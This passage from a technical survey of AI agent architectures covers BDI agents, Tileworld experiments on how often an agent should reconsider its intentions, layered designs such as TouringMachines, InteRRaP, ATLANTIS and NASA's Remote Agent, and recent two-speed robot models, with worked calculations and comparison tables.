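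Ljungberg and Lucas give an example in which three aircraft would naturally land at 01:01, 01:02 and 01:03, but must land three minutes apart. Landing the first at 01:01 would delay the others by two and four minutes, so OASIS speeds it up to land at 01:00. The others then land at 01:03 and 01:06, one and three minutes late. The second aircraft has to slow down from 300 to 280 knots. When it passes a radio beacon a minute later than expected, its agent keeps its goal but changes the means by putting the speed back to 300 knots, and the aircraft still lands at 01:03.

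The agent that sequenced the landings used single-minded commitment. It kept its sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it recalculate the sequence, although classical decision theory would have required it to.

In 1992 OASIS ran in simulation on realistic peak traffic of 65 arrivals in three and a half hours. By 1995 it was receiving live radar data at the airport, and according to *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)* the prototype completed its operational tests that April. Its developers planned to release a commercial version, HORIZON, in late 1997. These accounts include no figure for the delay OASIS saved. Conventional programs were already ordering landings at Frankfurt and at Orly near Paris, though both handled only one runway at a time. The Frankfurt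 program, written in Fortran and C, had been in use since 1989.

Changing the rules for pilots' tactics in an air combat simulator took two months when they were written in Fortran. Rao and Georgeff reported that a change took less than a day after the developers replaced the rules with PRS-style plans. This is evidence that such programs are easier for people to change, but not that they make better decisions.

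### Objections and replies

A PRS agent can choose only from the plans in its library, which somebody has to write, so a version of Ginsberg's complaint about universal plans applies to it: designers can't foresee everything. Rao and Georgeff replied that a programmer can start with plans for the essential situations and add others one at a time without changing the old ones, because each plan has its own trigger and context. In fields such as spaceflight, experts have already written most of the procedures. Later BDI languages also let an agent call a planner when it has no suitable plan, and some recent designs get plans from a language model. The objection still applies where there are no written procedures to draw on, and adding a plan is safe only if it doesn't interfere with the others, as the robot with two reports of dirt shows.

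BDI agents of this period didn't learn. PRS could follow a bad plan repeatedly without changing it. Wooldridge and the panel's other organisers raised this with its members and also complained that the model made no specific provision for interaction between agents. Pollack answered that Bratman's claim is about how intentions limit deliberation, so it only has to be compatible with learning, and she saw nothing in it that made learning harder. Milind Tambe, who worked on Soar, a rival architecture based on a theory of human cognition, thought BDI systems could borrow Soar's method of storing the results of its reasoning as new rules. Researchers later built BDI agents that learn from experience which situations each plan works in. The learning came from outside Bratman's theory, which doesn't explain where good plans come from.

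Theorists worried most about the gap between logic and program. In the logics, belief, desire and intention are operators with precise meanings, while PRS stores them as lists of data. A result proved in the logic therefore holds for the program only if the lists behave as the axioms require. One reply was to match the logic to the program piece by piece. For example, the axiom that goals must be possible becomes a rule that *options* never returns anything the agent believes to be impossible. Rao and Georgeff also used the logics to check designs in advance, and suggested choosing different axioms for different applications.

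For AgentSpeak(L), Rao instead began with a language that a computer could run and defined exactly what its interpreter does at each step, so that proofs could apply to the program itself. Pollack thought that formal work was unlikely to have much impact unless it supported specific algorithms. She listed algorithms that IRMA agents still needed, including one for deciding when to fill in the details of a partial plan, which as far as she knew nobody had yet investigated.

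## Experiments on how often an agent should reconsider, 1990 to 2004

Bratman and his co-authors left designers to decide when an agent should reconsider its intentions. An agent that reconsiders constantly gets nothing done, but one that never reconsiders wastes effort on goals it can no longer achieve or has no reason to pursue. From 1990 researchers tried to measure how often an agent should reconsider, mostly in a simulated world called the Tileworld.

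A BDI agent decides whether to reconsider its intentions by calling a function, `reconsider`, after each action and belief update. If the function returns yes, the agent generates and filters its options again. If it returns no, the agent takes the next step of its plan. Payne counts the answer as right if the agent deliberates and changes its intentions, or if it doesn't deliberate and would not have changed them.

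This standard ignores how much the change is worth. By this measure, the repair robot Rosie is right to stop and deliberate whenever it then chooses a slightly better repair, even if the improvement was too small to justify the deliberation. The standard also assumes that `reconsider` takes much less computation than deliberation, because otherwise the agent gains little by running it first.

### The Tileworld

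Pollack and Ringuette built the simulation in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) to test the reasoning strategy behind IRMA, which Pollack had helped to design. The agent moves around a grid that contains tiles, holes and obstacles, and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter chooses, so a hole may vanish while the agent is heading for it. The experimenter can also change how much the holes differ in difficulty and reward, and the agent's rules for when to think.

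The first version of Tileworld gave an agent little to deliberate about, because its only goals were to fill holes, and a hole was worth the same however the agent filled it. Pollack's group later gave the tiles and holes shapes, with extra points for a match. An agent could then carry several tiles at once, but carrying more burned more fuel, and the agent had to visit a gas station before it ran out. It could also earn points by stockpiling tiles at particular places.

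### Bold and cautious agents

The experiment textbooks usually cite is in Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used agents built with PRS and a simplified Tileworld without tiles, in which an agent scored by reaching a hole before it disappeared. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have earned. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and how bold the agent was, meaning how much of a plan it carried out before reconsidering. The most cautious agents reconsidered after every step, and the boldest finished the whole plan before reconsidering.

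Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, where cautious agents wasted time checking plans that were still good. In fast-changing worlds cautious agents could do better, because they noticed when a goal was lost and took new opportunities. This advantage shrank when planning took longer.

Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that reconsidered only after certain events, such as the target hole disappearing or a nearer one appearing. These agents did better than merely bold agents because they could drop a lost goal without stopping to think at every step.

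### A worked example

A small calculation shows why the best strategy depends on the speed of the world. Suppose that each hole is 10 moves away when the agent chooses it, and that there is always another hole 10 moves away. During each move, the target hole has a probability $q$ of vanishing. Making a plan takes $p = 0.1$ of the time of a move, and for simplicity holes don't vanish while the agent is planning. There are three agents:

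- The bold agent plans once, makes all 10 moves, and only then finds out whether the hole is still there.
- The cautious agent makes a new plan before every move, and chooses another hole if the first has gone.
- The selective agent plans once, but it notices immediately, and at no cost, if the hole vanishes. It then plans a route to another.

Each agent reaches any given hole with probability $(1-q)^{10}$, because the hole has to survive 10 moves. The agents differ only in how long they spend on each hole. The expected number of moves until the agent reaches the hole or the hole vanishes is

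$$m = \frac{1-(1-q)^{10}}{q}$$

which is close to 10 when $q$ is tiny and about 6.5 when $q$ is 10%. The bold agent spends $10 + p$ on each hole, the cautious agent $m(1+p)$ and the selective agent $m + p$. Dividing the probability of success by these times gives the average number of holes each agent reaches in the time it takes to make 1,000 moves:

| Chance that the hole vanishes, per move | Bold | Cautious | Selective |
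|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 91 | 99 |
| 1% | 90 | 86 | 94 |
| 2% | 81 | 81 | 88 |
| 5% | 59 | 68 | 74 |
| 10% | 35 | 49 | 53 |
| 20% | 11 | 22 | 24 |

The bold and cautious agents score equally when the chance is just under 2%. In a world that doesn't change, the cautious agent loses about 8% of its score to needless planning. At 10%, the bold agent makes over a third of its moves towards holes that have already gone. The selective agent never does worse than either, though the calculation favours it by ignoring the effort of noticing that a hole has vanished. The calculation also leaves out holes that appear nearby, which an agent that replans often could exploit.

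The result depends heavily on planning being quick. If making a plan takes as long as a move, and holes can also vanish during planning, the cautious agent needs a hole to last for the time of 20 moves. The bold agent needs it to last for only 11, and does better at every rate of change.

### Pollack's larger experiment

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in the richer Tileworld, using a filter closer to the one in IRMA. Her group tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The least committed agent interrupted its actions to weigh every change it perceived, while the most committed seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

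On average, the most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every speed. The difference never exceeded about 0.11 on the normalised effectiveness scale and was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest speeds. In the slowest world, scores varied a lot between trials because an agent could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything.

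Between these extremes, the advantage of commitment first rose with the speed of change and then fell. Pollack attributes this to two effects that both grow as the world changes faster. An agent that thinks too much has less time to respond to each option, while an agent that ignores new options misses more of them, and each miss matters more when it can complete only a few of the tasks anyway. She also found that beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed did not help it, and making it less committed did no further harm.

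Pollack's least committed agent never came out ahead, whereas the cautious agents in Payne's summary of Kinny and Georgeff sometimes did. One likely reason is that thinking takes time, and an agent that weighs every change must think most often when the world changes quickly. Another may be that IRMA's override lets even a strongly committed agent consider an important new option.

### Agents that choose for themselves

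In all these experiments the designer fixed the agent's boldness in advance. That is a problem if nobody knows beforehand how fast the world will change, or if the speed varies. Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001) described an agent that chooses how bold to be while it runs.

They adapted a theory by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats thinking as one more action. The agent always has a default action, which here is the next step of its plan. It can take that step or deliberate first, and it should deliberate only if

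$$\text{expected benefit of deliberating} - \text{cost of the time it takes} > 0$$

For example, if deliberating has an even chance of finding a hole 4 moves nearer, it saves 2 moves on average. The agent should deliberate if that takes less time than 2 moves, and otherwise keep walking.

An agent can't usually calculate this benefit exactly, since it would have to know what it was going to conclude. Russell and Wefald therefore had the agent consider one piece of deliberation at a time, as though it had to act immediately afterwards. Schut and Wooldridge simplified the problem further by allowing only one kind of deliberation, which is choosing a new hole. Their agent deliberates if

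$$\frac{\text{average distance to a square on the grid}}{\text{number of new holes expected since it last deliberated}} < \text{distance to its target}$$

The left side is a rough estimate of how far away the nearest new hole might be. In the middle of a 20-by-20 grid, an agent that can move diagonally is about 7 moves from the average square. If its target is 5 moves away and it expects that one new hole has appeared, it carries on, because 7 is more than 5. If it expects two, it deliberates, because 7 divided by 2 is 3.5, which is less than 5. The agent knows only how often holes appear on average, not when or where they do.

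Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold one and a cautious one on such a grid, running 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each setting. A new hole appeared every 60 to 240 ticks and lasted for 240 to 960, so there were about four holes at a time. They varied the world's speed relative to the agent's from 1 to 80. A typical hole lasted long enough for 600 moves at a speed of 1 and for seven or eight at a speed of 80.

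When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one up to a world speed of about 28 and worse at higher speeds. At a speed of 28, a typical hole lasts for about 21 moves, roughly the time it takes to cross the grid. The adaptive agent did better than both at every speed, and it became less committed as the world sped up.

The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is odd when planning takes no time. In the calculation above, the cautious agent would never do worse than the bold one if $p$ were zero. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan when little is changing, but this doesn't explain how planning that takes no time could lower the cautious agent's score.

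When planning took time, the adaptive agent's lead shrank. With four steps for each plan, the longest time tested, it was about as effective as the bold agent, and the cautious agent's effectiveness fell most. Schut and Wooldridge still rank the adaptive agent above the bold one because it made far fewer moves. This is reasonable for a battery-powered robot, but moves in their Tileworld did not reduce the score.

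The adaptive agent also reconsidered more often as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is making a long plan, so it should replan sooner. But the theory they started from also counts the time spent thinking against reconsidering. Their rule for the Tileworld leaves this out and uses only distances and the number of new holes, which may be partly why the agent lost its lead.

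### Reconsideration as a decision problem

The adaptive agent is one answer to the general question of how a machine should divide limited time between thinking and acting. *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) compares three approaches, including Russell and Wefald's, which chooses between thinking and acting at each moment. An earlier approach, by Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean, suits procedures whose answers improve the longer they run, and divides the available time among them to get the best overall result.

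The third approach, bounded optimality, judges the whole agent instead of its separate decisions. An agent is bounded optimal if it behaves as well as possible given its computing resources. This avoids a regress in the other two approaches, in which the agent spends time deciding whether to deliberate. However, finding a bounded optimal agent may be very hard.

Schut, Wooldridge and Simon Parsons also modelled reconsideration as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that can't see the full state of the world and chooses actions to maximise its expected long-run reward. In their version, one of the actions is to deliberate. A program can solve the model before the agent runs, so the agent only has to look up whether to deliberate or act. This did better than the earlier methods in their tests, but the designer must supply the probabilities of each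 change, and solving these models is slow for all but small problems.

### From the grid to real environments

Pollack writes that her group deliberately made the Tileworld artificial, giving up realism, at least in the short run, so that it could control its experiments. The general pattern probably carries over, because any agent that takes time to think in a changing world has to balance that time against the opportunities it misses by not reconsidering. Pollack expected a similar rise and fall in other environments, and thought the position of the peak would indicate how much thinking reduced performance there compared with missed opportunities.

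These crossing points do not carry over to other settings. The value of 28 depends on the size of the grid, how long holes last and how long planning takes, and the 2% in the worked example results from the distance and planning time chosen for it. According to *Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents*, even the Tileworld, perhaps the most adjustable of the standard test worlds, has few features that an experimenter can easily isolate and measure.

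Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent also had several advantages that a robot would lack. It saw the whole grid, its moves always worked, and it was told how often holes appeared, a rate that never changed during a run. They proposed that a later agent learn such rates for itself.

In these Tileworld experiments, deliberation means picking the nearest hole, which a program can do perfectly. An agent choosing between repairing a machine and ordering a new one may think for longer and still choose wrongly, so its designer has to estimate how good its deliberation is as well as how long it takes.

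In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues took a step towards real robots. Their example is Milou, a robot that has to fetch food in a factory. They combined a BDI program, which chooses what the robot should do, with a navigation system based on fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "close to the wall" can be partly true. The navigation system deals with obstacles, so the BDI program doesn't have to reconsider its intentions every time somebody steps in front of the robot.

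## Agents built in layers, from 1989

Milou's navigation system steers around people while its BDI program decides where the robot should go. Wooldridge's fourth class, layered agents, makes this division of labour a general design. The main reason is speed. If a car travels at 10 metres per second and every decision goes through a planner that takes two seconds, the car covers 20 metres before it responds to a child in the road. A simple rule that checks for obstacles fifty times a second cuts this to 20 centimetres, but it can't find the way to the station. Designers therefore gave each job its own program and ran the programs side by side.

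The alternative to layering is to use the same machinery for everything, as PRS does. Ferguson (1992), in *TouringMachines*, his Cambridge doctoral thesis, points out that such an agent can apply all its reasoning to every action, but has to keep deciding whether to think or act. In a layered agent, the fast program acts without waiting for that decision, but the designer has to decide what happens when the programs conflict.

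### Horizontal and vertical layers

Wooldridge sorts layered designs by how information and control flow through them. In horizontal layering, every layer receives the sensor input and proposes actions, as if it were a small agent. In vertical layering, at most one layer receives the input and at most one produces the output. In a one-pass vertical design, control passes through each layer in turn until the last one acts. In a two-pass design, information travels up to the top layer and control comes back down. Wooldridge compares this to an organisation where reports go up and orders come down.

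Horizontal layering is easy to understand, because an agent that needs $n$ kinds of behaviour gets $n$ layers. But the layers compete, so the designer usually adds a mediator that decides which of them has control. If each layer can suggest $m$ actions, any suggestion from the first can coincide with any from the second, and so on, which gives

$$m \times m \times \dots \times m = m^n$$

combinations for the designer to consider. In a vertical design, each layer deals only with its neighbours. There are $n-1$ boundaries between $n$ layers, and at most $m \times m$ pairs of actions at each, so the total is at most $m^2(n-1)$.

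| Layers | Actions per layer | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 64 | 32 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 100 |

With two layers the counts are equal, but the horizontal count grows exponentially as the designer adds layers. Both counts are rough. They include many harmless combinations, such as every layer suggesting braking, and they omit the state of the road, which may also affect the right choice between "turn left" and "carry on".

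In a vertically layered agent, a decision may have to pass through several layers, so a fault in any one of them can disable the whole agent.

### TouringMachines

Wooldridge's example of horizontal layering is Ferguson's TouringMachines. These are simulated vehicles that must reach a destination by a deadline, on streets with kerbs, walls, traffic lights and other vehicles. In the tests, time advanced in slices of half a second. In each slice, three layers read the sensors together and each can submit one command, but the vehicle carries out at most one:

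- The reactive layer has rules that link situations directly to actions.
- The planning layer works out a route by filling in plan outlines from a library.
- The modelling layer keeps models of the vehicle itself and of others, including their likely intentions, and uses them to predict conflicts.

The reactive layer has seven rules. One turns a moving vehicle away from a kerb, at the same angle as it approached, when the kerb is in front of it and closer than a set threshold, such as half a metre. Other rules stop the vehicle before a wall, slow it to the speed of a vehicle close in front, and turn it 20 degrees when an obstacle is within a metre. If several rules apply, the layer submits the command triggered by the nearest object.

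These rules take no account of the past or the future, so dodging one obstacle can send the vehicle into another. They can also override the vehicle's other goals. A vehicle waiting at a red light will drive through it to avoid being hit from behind.

Two kinds of control rule settle conflicts between layers. Censor rules run at the start of each slice and remove items from a layer's input. Suppressor rules run at the end and delete commands. Wooldridge swaps the verbs "censor" and "suppress" in his description, but the rule he prints is a censor. When the sensors detect a particular obstacle, obstacle-6, the rule deletes the record of it from the reactive layer's input, leaving the other layers to deal with it. When the vehicle intends to overtake, one of Ferguson's suppressors deletes the reactive layer's command to steer away from a lane marking.

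Suppose that obstacle-6 is a van that has broken down in the vehicle's lane:

1. The van comes into sensor range. It is too far away to trigger a reactive rule, and the planning layer's command is to carry on to the next junction. The modelling layer projects the vehicle's movement forward, predicts a collision, and sends the planning layer an intention to overtake.
2. The planning layer submits a turn towards the other side of the road. As the vehicle nears the lane marking, the reactive layer submits a turn back, and the suppressor rule deletes it.
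3. The vehicle passes within a metre of the van. The reactive layer would normally turn it away by 20 degrees, but the censor rule has removed the van from that layer's input.
4. Once the vehicle is past the van, the planning layer steers it back into its lane.

The censor rule makes overtaking possible, but if the van starts rolling, the fastest layer can't respond and the vehicle has to rely on the slower ones. A designer who wants to cover that case needs another rule. Müller (1998), in *Architectures and applications of intelligent agents*, thinks this need for more rules is the design's main weakness. Any layer can interact with any other, so a complex application needs a large number of control rules, and keeping them consistent is "a very hard problem".

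Ferguson's tests show how much the timing of predictions matters. In one, a vehicle followed another towards a red light. When the follower reasoned only about how the leader would respond to the light, it foresaw that the leader would stop, but needed another half second to work out that the stopped leader would be in its way, and ran into it. When the follower reasoned one step further, it foresaw both problems at once and stopped in time. Ferguson had deliberately made the reactive layers insensitive in this test, so it measures what the modelling layer adds and is weak evidence of how safe a complete vehicle would be.

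How far ahead a vehicle should predict depended on the environment, as the best degree of boldness did in the Tileworld. A vehicle that predicted three slices ahead decided to stop for a red light half a second before the light changed, and was stopped when it turned green. A vehicle that predicted one slice ahead drove through on green. But when a wall blocked the road, the second vehicle noticed it too late and hit it, while the first stopped.

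### InteRRaP

InteRRaP, designed at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), replaced the control rules with a fixed order of command. As described in *The Agent Architecture InteRRaP* (Müller and Pischel, 1993), it combined ready-made patterns of behaviour with planning. Later versions had three vertical layers with two-pass control. It was tested mainly in a simulated loading dock, where forklift robots moved boxes between trucks and shelves and often got in each other's way. The DFKI researchers also tried it on miniature robots.

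The three layers are a behaviour-based layer for emergencies and routines, a local planning layer for the agent's own goals, and a cooperative planning layer for dealing with other agents. Müller and Pischel (1994) explain in *Integrating Agent Interaction into a Planner-Reactor Architecture* that these layers correspond to three amounts of knowledge a forklift may need. If another forklift approaches very quickly, the forklift has to dodge, whatever its goals. If another forklift is standing in front of it, this is a problem only if it is trying to go forward. Other conflicts depend on what both forklifts are trying to do.

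Fischer, Müller and Pischel, in *Unifying Control in a Layered Agent Architecture*, describe two ways for the layers to communicate. A layer that can't deal with a situation sends a request upwards with a description of the situation and the goal, so activation moves up only as far as it has to. When a higher layer has decided what to do, it sends commitments down for the layer below to carry out.

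Suppose an InteRRaP vehicle meets the same broken-down van:

1. The behaviour-based layer receives the sensor data. There is no emergency, and it has no routine for a blocked lane, so it passes the situation up to the local planning layer.
2. The local planning layer selects a plan for passing an obstacle: move out, drive past, move back in.
3. Before the vehicle moves out, a car approaches from the other direction and needs the same gap. A good solution depends on the other car's goals, so the local planning layer passes the problem up to the cooperative layer.
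4. The cooperative layer exchanges messages with the other car, and they agree that the other car will go first. It sends down a partial plan to wait until the car has passed and then overtake the van.
5. The local planning layer turns this into calls to driving routines, which the behaviour-based layer carries out. If a child steps into the road at any point, the behaviour-based layer brakes immediately.

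In the TouringMachines version, the modelling layer would have had to predict what the oncoming car would do. InteRRaP's cooperative layer can negotiate, but this helps only if the other driver or machine can take part.

Conflicts can still occur inside the bottom layer. A forklift that approaches a shelf to pick up a box may trigger its own obstacle avoidance. In Müller and Pischel's solution, each active pattern of behaviour publishes a description of the states that must not occur while it is running, and every other pattern checks these descriptions before it acts. They had to restrict what the descriptions can express to keep this check quick.

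Müller acknowledges that InteRRaP gives up flexibility for simplicity, since a layer becomes active only if the one below it can't handle the situation. For example, forklifts with a routine for dodging each other may keep dodging even if agreeing on a one-way system would be much faster.

### Three layers on real robots

Roboticists were moving in the same direction, and in the summer of 1989 a group completed Tooth, a robot 30 centimetres long with two small processors, each with about 2,000 bytes of memory. It searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. A year later Rocky III did a similar job outdoors with the same kind of program. Gat reports that both ran many dozens of trials without failing, unlike Herbert, which had the much harder task of finding its cans by vision.

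Tooth's program had layers, as Brooks's robots did, but the higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their results. Giving the robot a new task meant rewriting the program. Around 1990, at least three groups solved this problem in nearly the same way, with a fast controller, a slow planner, and a third component between them that chose which behaviour to run. James Firby's 1989 thesis contains the earliest description of this design. The two best-known versions are ATLANTIS, by Gat, and 3T, by Peter Bonasso and colleagues.

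Gat thinks there is a good reason for having exactly three components, and it concerns stored information. Anything a robot stores can stop matching the world, but a robot that stores nothing has no protection against sensor errors such as the vanishing wall. Gat's answer is to divide programs according to what they store:

| ATLANTIS | 3T | What it stores | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Skill layer | Almost nothing | Runs feedback loops, such as following a wall |
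| Sequencer | Sequencing layer | Memories of the past | Chooses which loop to run and responds to failures |
| Deliberator | Planning layer | Predictions of the future | Plans, and does other slow computations |

The controller may briefly remember something, such as having just hit an obstacle, but the memory must expire after a fixed time so that any mismatch with the world is also brief. Gat considers it impossible to write behaviours that never fail on a real robot, so each of the controller's behaviours must detect when it has failed, and the sequencer can then try something else. The sequencer remembers what the robot has done but doesn't search through possible futures, because that could take too long. The deliberator has no such limits, and the robot may switch behaviours several times while the deliberator computes.

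In 3T the planner is in charge and gives the sequencer a plan to carry out, whereas in ATLANTIS the sequencer runs the robot and calls the planner when it needs an answer.

Gat's main example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot 12 inches across with a ring of sonar sensors, which competed in a 1993 robot contest. In one event it had to deliver coffee in a maze. It had a map but not its starting position. Alfred found a wall and followed it, and the sequencer recorded each turn. The deliberator compared the turns with the map until only one place matched. Alfred then searched the possible locations of the coffeepot and drove to the delivery point. It had no sensor for coffeepots, so people had to tell it when it was near one. It was the only robot to complete the event, and it came second in another that involved escaping from an office. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days.

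The deliberator's algorithms were simple exhaustive searches, which Gat calls trivial. He argues for the design because the sequencer let a robot do a complicated job with very simple planning. A single contest is limited evidence, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from the programmer's skill. Gat also admits that he sometimes didn't keep the layers separate. After a collision, Alfred had to back up immediately to relieve the strain on its motors, so Gat put that response in the controller, although ideally it belonged in the sequencer.

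Some robot teams still use layered designs. *RoboCup Logistics League Graz Robust and Intelligent Production System GRIPS* (2023) describes the system of a Graz team that competes in a robot logistics league, which has a scheduler, a mid-level controller and a low-level controller. Only adjacent layers may communicate, and the top layer also makes sure that no two robots use the same resource at once.

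### Remote Agent

NASA tested a layered design in space in May 1999, when a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a probe that tested new technology on its way to an asteroid. A planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule with flexible start and end times. An executive, written in a sequencing language that Gat had developed, broke each activity into commands. A third part compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out which components had failed. Beneath them, conventional flight software handled real-time control.

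Planning was slow on the onboard computer, so each plan included time for making the next one. If a plan failed and the executive could not repair it, the executive was to put the spacecraft into a safe standby state until the planner produced another.

The experiment began on 17 May. Remote Agent fired the ion engine and took pictures for navigation, but the next day it failed to switch the engine off when the plan required it, and the ground team stopped the experiment. Two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) in the executive were each waiting for the other. Faults of this type arise in the following way:

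1. The first thread checks whether an event has happened, and finds that it hasn't.
2. Before the first thread can go to sleep, the second thread signals that the event has now happened.
3. The first thread goes to sleep to wait for a signal that has already been sent, and never wakes up.

The programmers had left out a lock that prevents this by making checking and going to sleep a single step. The gap between the two steps is so short that the fault had not appeared in ground tests. The team found the cause within hours, and on 21 May Remote Agent completed a shorter run. The engineers also simulated failures during the experiment. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that stopped responding, and when a thruster seemed to be stuck off, it switched to a way of steering that didn't need that thruster. NASA counted all the experiment's objectives as met.

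### Robot models with two speeds

Robots that run on neural networks now have a similar division. A large vision-language model, which takes in images and text, can interpret an instruction such as "put the cup in the drawer". But it may take a tenth of a second to answer, which is too slow to control a hand. In 2025 several companies therefore paired such a model with a smaller, faster network that controls the motors.

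| Model | Slow part, runs per second | Fast part, actions per second |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1 (NVIDIA, March 2025) | 10 | 120 |
| Helix (Figure, February 2025) | 7 to 9 | 200 |

In NVIDIA's tests on tabletop tasks with a real humanoid robot, GR00T N1 succeeded in 76.8% of attempts on average, compared with 46.4% for Diffusion Policy, a widely used method that learns movements from demonstrations. With a tenth of the demonstrations, GR00T N1 succeeded in 42.6% of attempts. The comparison doesn't show how much the two speeds contributed, because GR00T N1 had also learned from a large amount of other data beforehand.

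Figure's Helix controls a humanoid's upper body. In June 2025 the company reported that the robot was handling parcels in about 4 seconds each and turning the barcode the right way about 95% of the time. Helix 02, from January 2026, added a third network underneath, which keeps the whole body balanced and runs 1,000 times a second. In Figure's demonstration, the robot spent four minutes emptying and reloading a dishwasher without help. A single demonstration that the company chose to publish doesn't show how often the robot fails.

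In these models the slow part guides the fast part without giving it a plan in words or symbols. In Helix it produces a list of numbers, and the fast network makes 22 to 29 moves before the next list arrives. Both networks receive the camera images, so the hand can adjust to a slipping cup between lists. Only the fast network sends commands to the motors, so the design needs no mediator. Figure trained the two together and gave the slow network slightly older images than the fast one, to match the delay on a real robot.

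### Unclear meaning and unexpected behaviour

Wooldridge considered layered architectures the most popular class in 1999, and a natural way to combine reactive, goal-directed and social behaviour. His main objection was that they lack the clear meaning of unlayered designs, especially logic-based ones, which makes it much harder to say what a layered agent believes. In the van example, the modelling layer has a record of the van but the reactive layer has none.

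The layers can also produce behaviour that nobody programmed. In one of Ferguson's tests, a large obstacle stood between a vehicle and its target. The reactive layer kept turning the vehicle away from the obstacle, and the modelling layer kept turning it back towards the target. When the vehicle could see 30 degrees to the front, it followed the edge of the obstacle and got round it, although it had no rule for following edges. When it could see only 25 degrees, it lost sight of the obstacle after each turn away and turned back just as often, so it drove almost straight ahead and hit the obstacle. Ferguson presents the first result as a useful behaviour that emerged from simpler ones. But a designer could hardly have predicted from the rules that narrowing the view by five degrees would cause a collision.

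Fischer and his co-authors replied to an earlier version of the objection, that layered designs rest on intuition and are too complex to analyse formally. They redesigned InteRRaP so that every layer has the same structure, in which one process recognises situations and activates goals, and another turns goals into intentions. The redesign makes the agent easier to describe and borrows the terms belief, goal and intention from BDI theory. But they say they use the theory conceptually rather than strictly, so the redesign doesn't provide the proofs that Rao and Georgeff's logics allow. They also criticise BDI theories for giving designers little guidance on how an agent should reach its decisions.

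Gat says the three-layer design comes from observing which algorithms work on robots, and he claims no theoretical basis for it. He also doubts that intelligence has a single elegant mechanism. His answer is reasonable for an engineer who can test a robot many times, but less reassuring for a spacecraft. The two-speed networks make the objection harder to answer, since nobody has defined what the numbers passing between the layers mean. Their designers can measure how often a robot succeeds, but they can't use those numbers to write a rule like Ferguson's censor, which refers to a particular obstacle.

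When the layers are ordinary programs, engineers can check parts of them formally. In 1997, NASA researchers analysed part of Remote Agent's executive with a model checker, a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified version of the code. They found five errors in how its threads worked together. The fault that stopped the flight experiment in 1999 was of the same kind as one of these, but in a part of the executive they had not analysed.

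## The 1999 classification and the trade-offs between the classes

Remote Agent contained a planner, a program that carried out the plans and a program that diagnosed faults. Calling it a layered agent describes how these parts fit together, but not how any of them makes decisions. Many agents are hard to classify for this reason, and researchers have divided the field in different ways. Wooldridge has used at least three classifications.

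### How the list changed

In their 1995 survey, Wooldridge and Jennings divided agent designs into three kinds. A deliberative agent has an explicit symbolic model of the world and decides by logical, or at least "pseudo-logical", reasoning. A reactive agent has neither the model nor the reasoning, and a hybrid agent combines the two approaches. They classed IRMA as deliberative and PRS as hybrid, although both use beliefs, desires and intentions.

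In the 1999 chapter, Wooldridge grouped those two systems in a BDI class. The other main hybrids, TouringMachines and InteRRaP, became examples of the layered class. He narrowed the deliberative kind to logic-based agents, which decide what to do by logical proof, and this left planners without an obvious place. STRIPS, for example, has a symbolic model, but it finds its actions by search and has no intentions in Bratman's sense.

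The textbook that followed, Wooldridge's *Introduction to Multiagent Systems* (2002), has one chapter on deductive reasoning agents, one on practical reasoning agents (the BDI class under another name), and one on reactive and hybrid agents together. The second edition (2009) keeps these chapters. Its practical reasoning chapter includes planning again, in a section on means-ends reasoning. The edition's examples of hybrid agents include Stanley, the Stanford robot car that won a desert race in 2005. The slides for that edition, *Deductive Reasoning Agents*, return to three kinds of agent, dating symbolic reasoning agents from 1956, reactive agents from 1985 and hybrid agents from 1990.

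### What each class costs

| | Logic-based | Reactive | BDI | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | No upper limit in first-order logic | Short and predictable | Short when it looks up a plan, longer when it reconsiders | Short in the bottom layer, long at the top |
| Memory | A database of formulas | Little or none, but a complete table can be huge | Beliefs, a plan library and intentions | Separate records for each layer |
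| Written by hand | Facts and rules, including what actions leave unchanged | Behaviours and their order of priority | Plans, and conditions for dropping them | Every layer, and a way to settle conflicts |
| Response to surprise | Only after the current proof ends | At the next sensor reading, if a rule covers it | Another plan from the library, if there is one | Reflexes at once, a new plan later |
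| Long-term goals | Can plan for them, slowly | Only implicit in the rules | Stored as intentions | Left to the upper layers |
| Proving properties | Easiest, because the program is logic | Possible for compiled agents, hard for hand-built ones | Possible in the logics, but harder for the programs | Hardest, though engineers can check parts |
| Typical failure | A correct answer that comes too late | Getting stuck or going back and forth | Persisting with a bad plan, or switching between plans | Layers that undo each other's work |

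The evidence behind the table comes from different robots and simulations doing different jobs, so it can't support an overall ranking of the classes. It is more useful for predicting what a change to the job will require. For example, the owner of the cleaning robot might ban it from the middle square, (1,1), because a cat sleeps there.

If the robot plans its routes by proof, as Green's program did, the designer adds a sentence saying that the square is off limits, and the robot works out a new route. However, it has to search every time it plans. The rules of Wooldridge's own logic-based robot name the squares of one fixed route, so the designer would have to write new rules.

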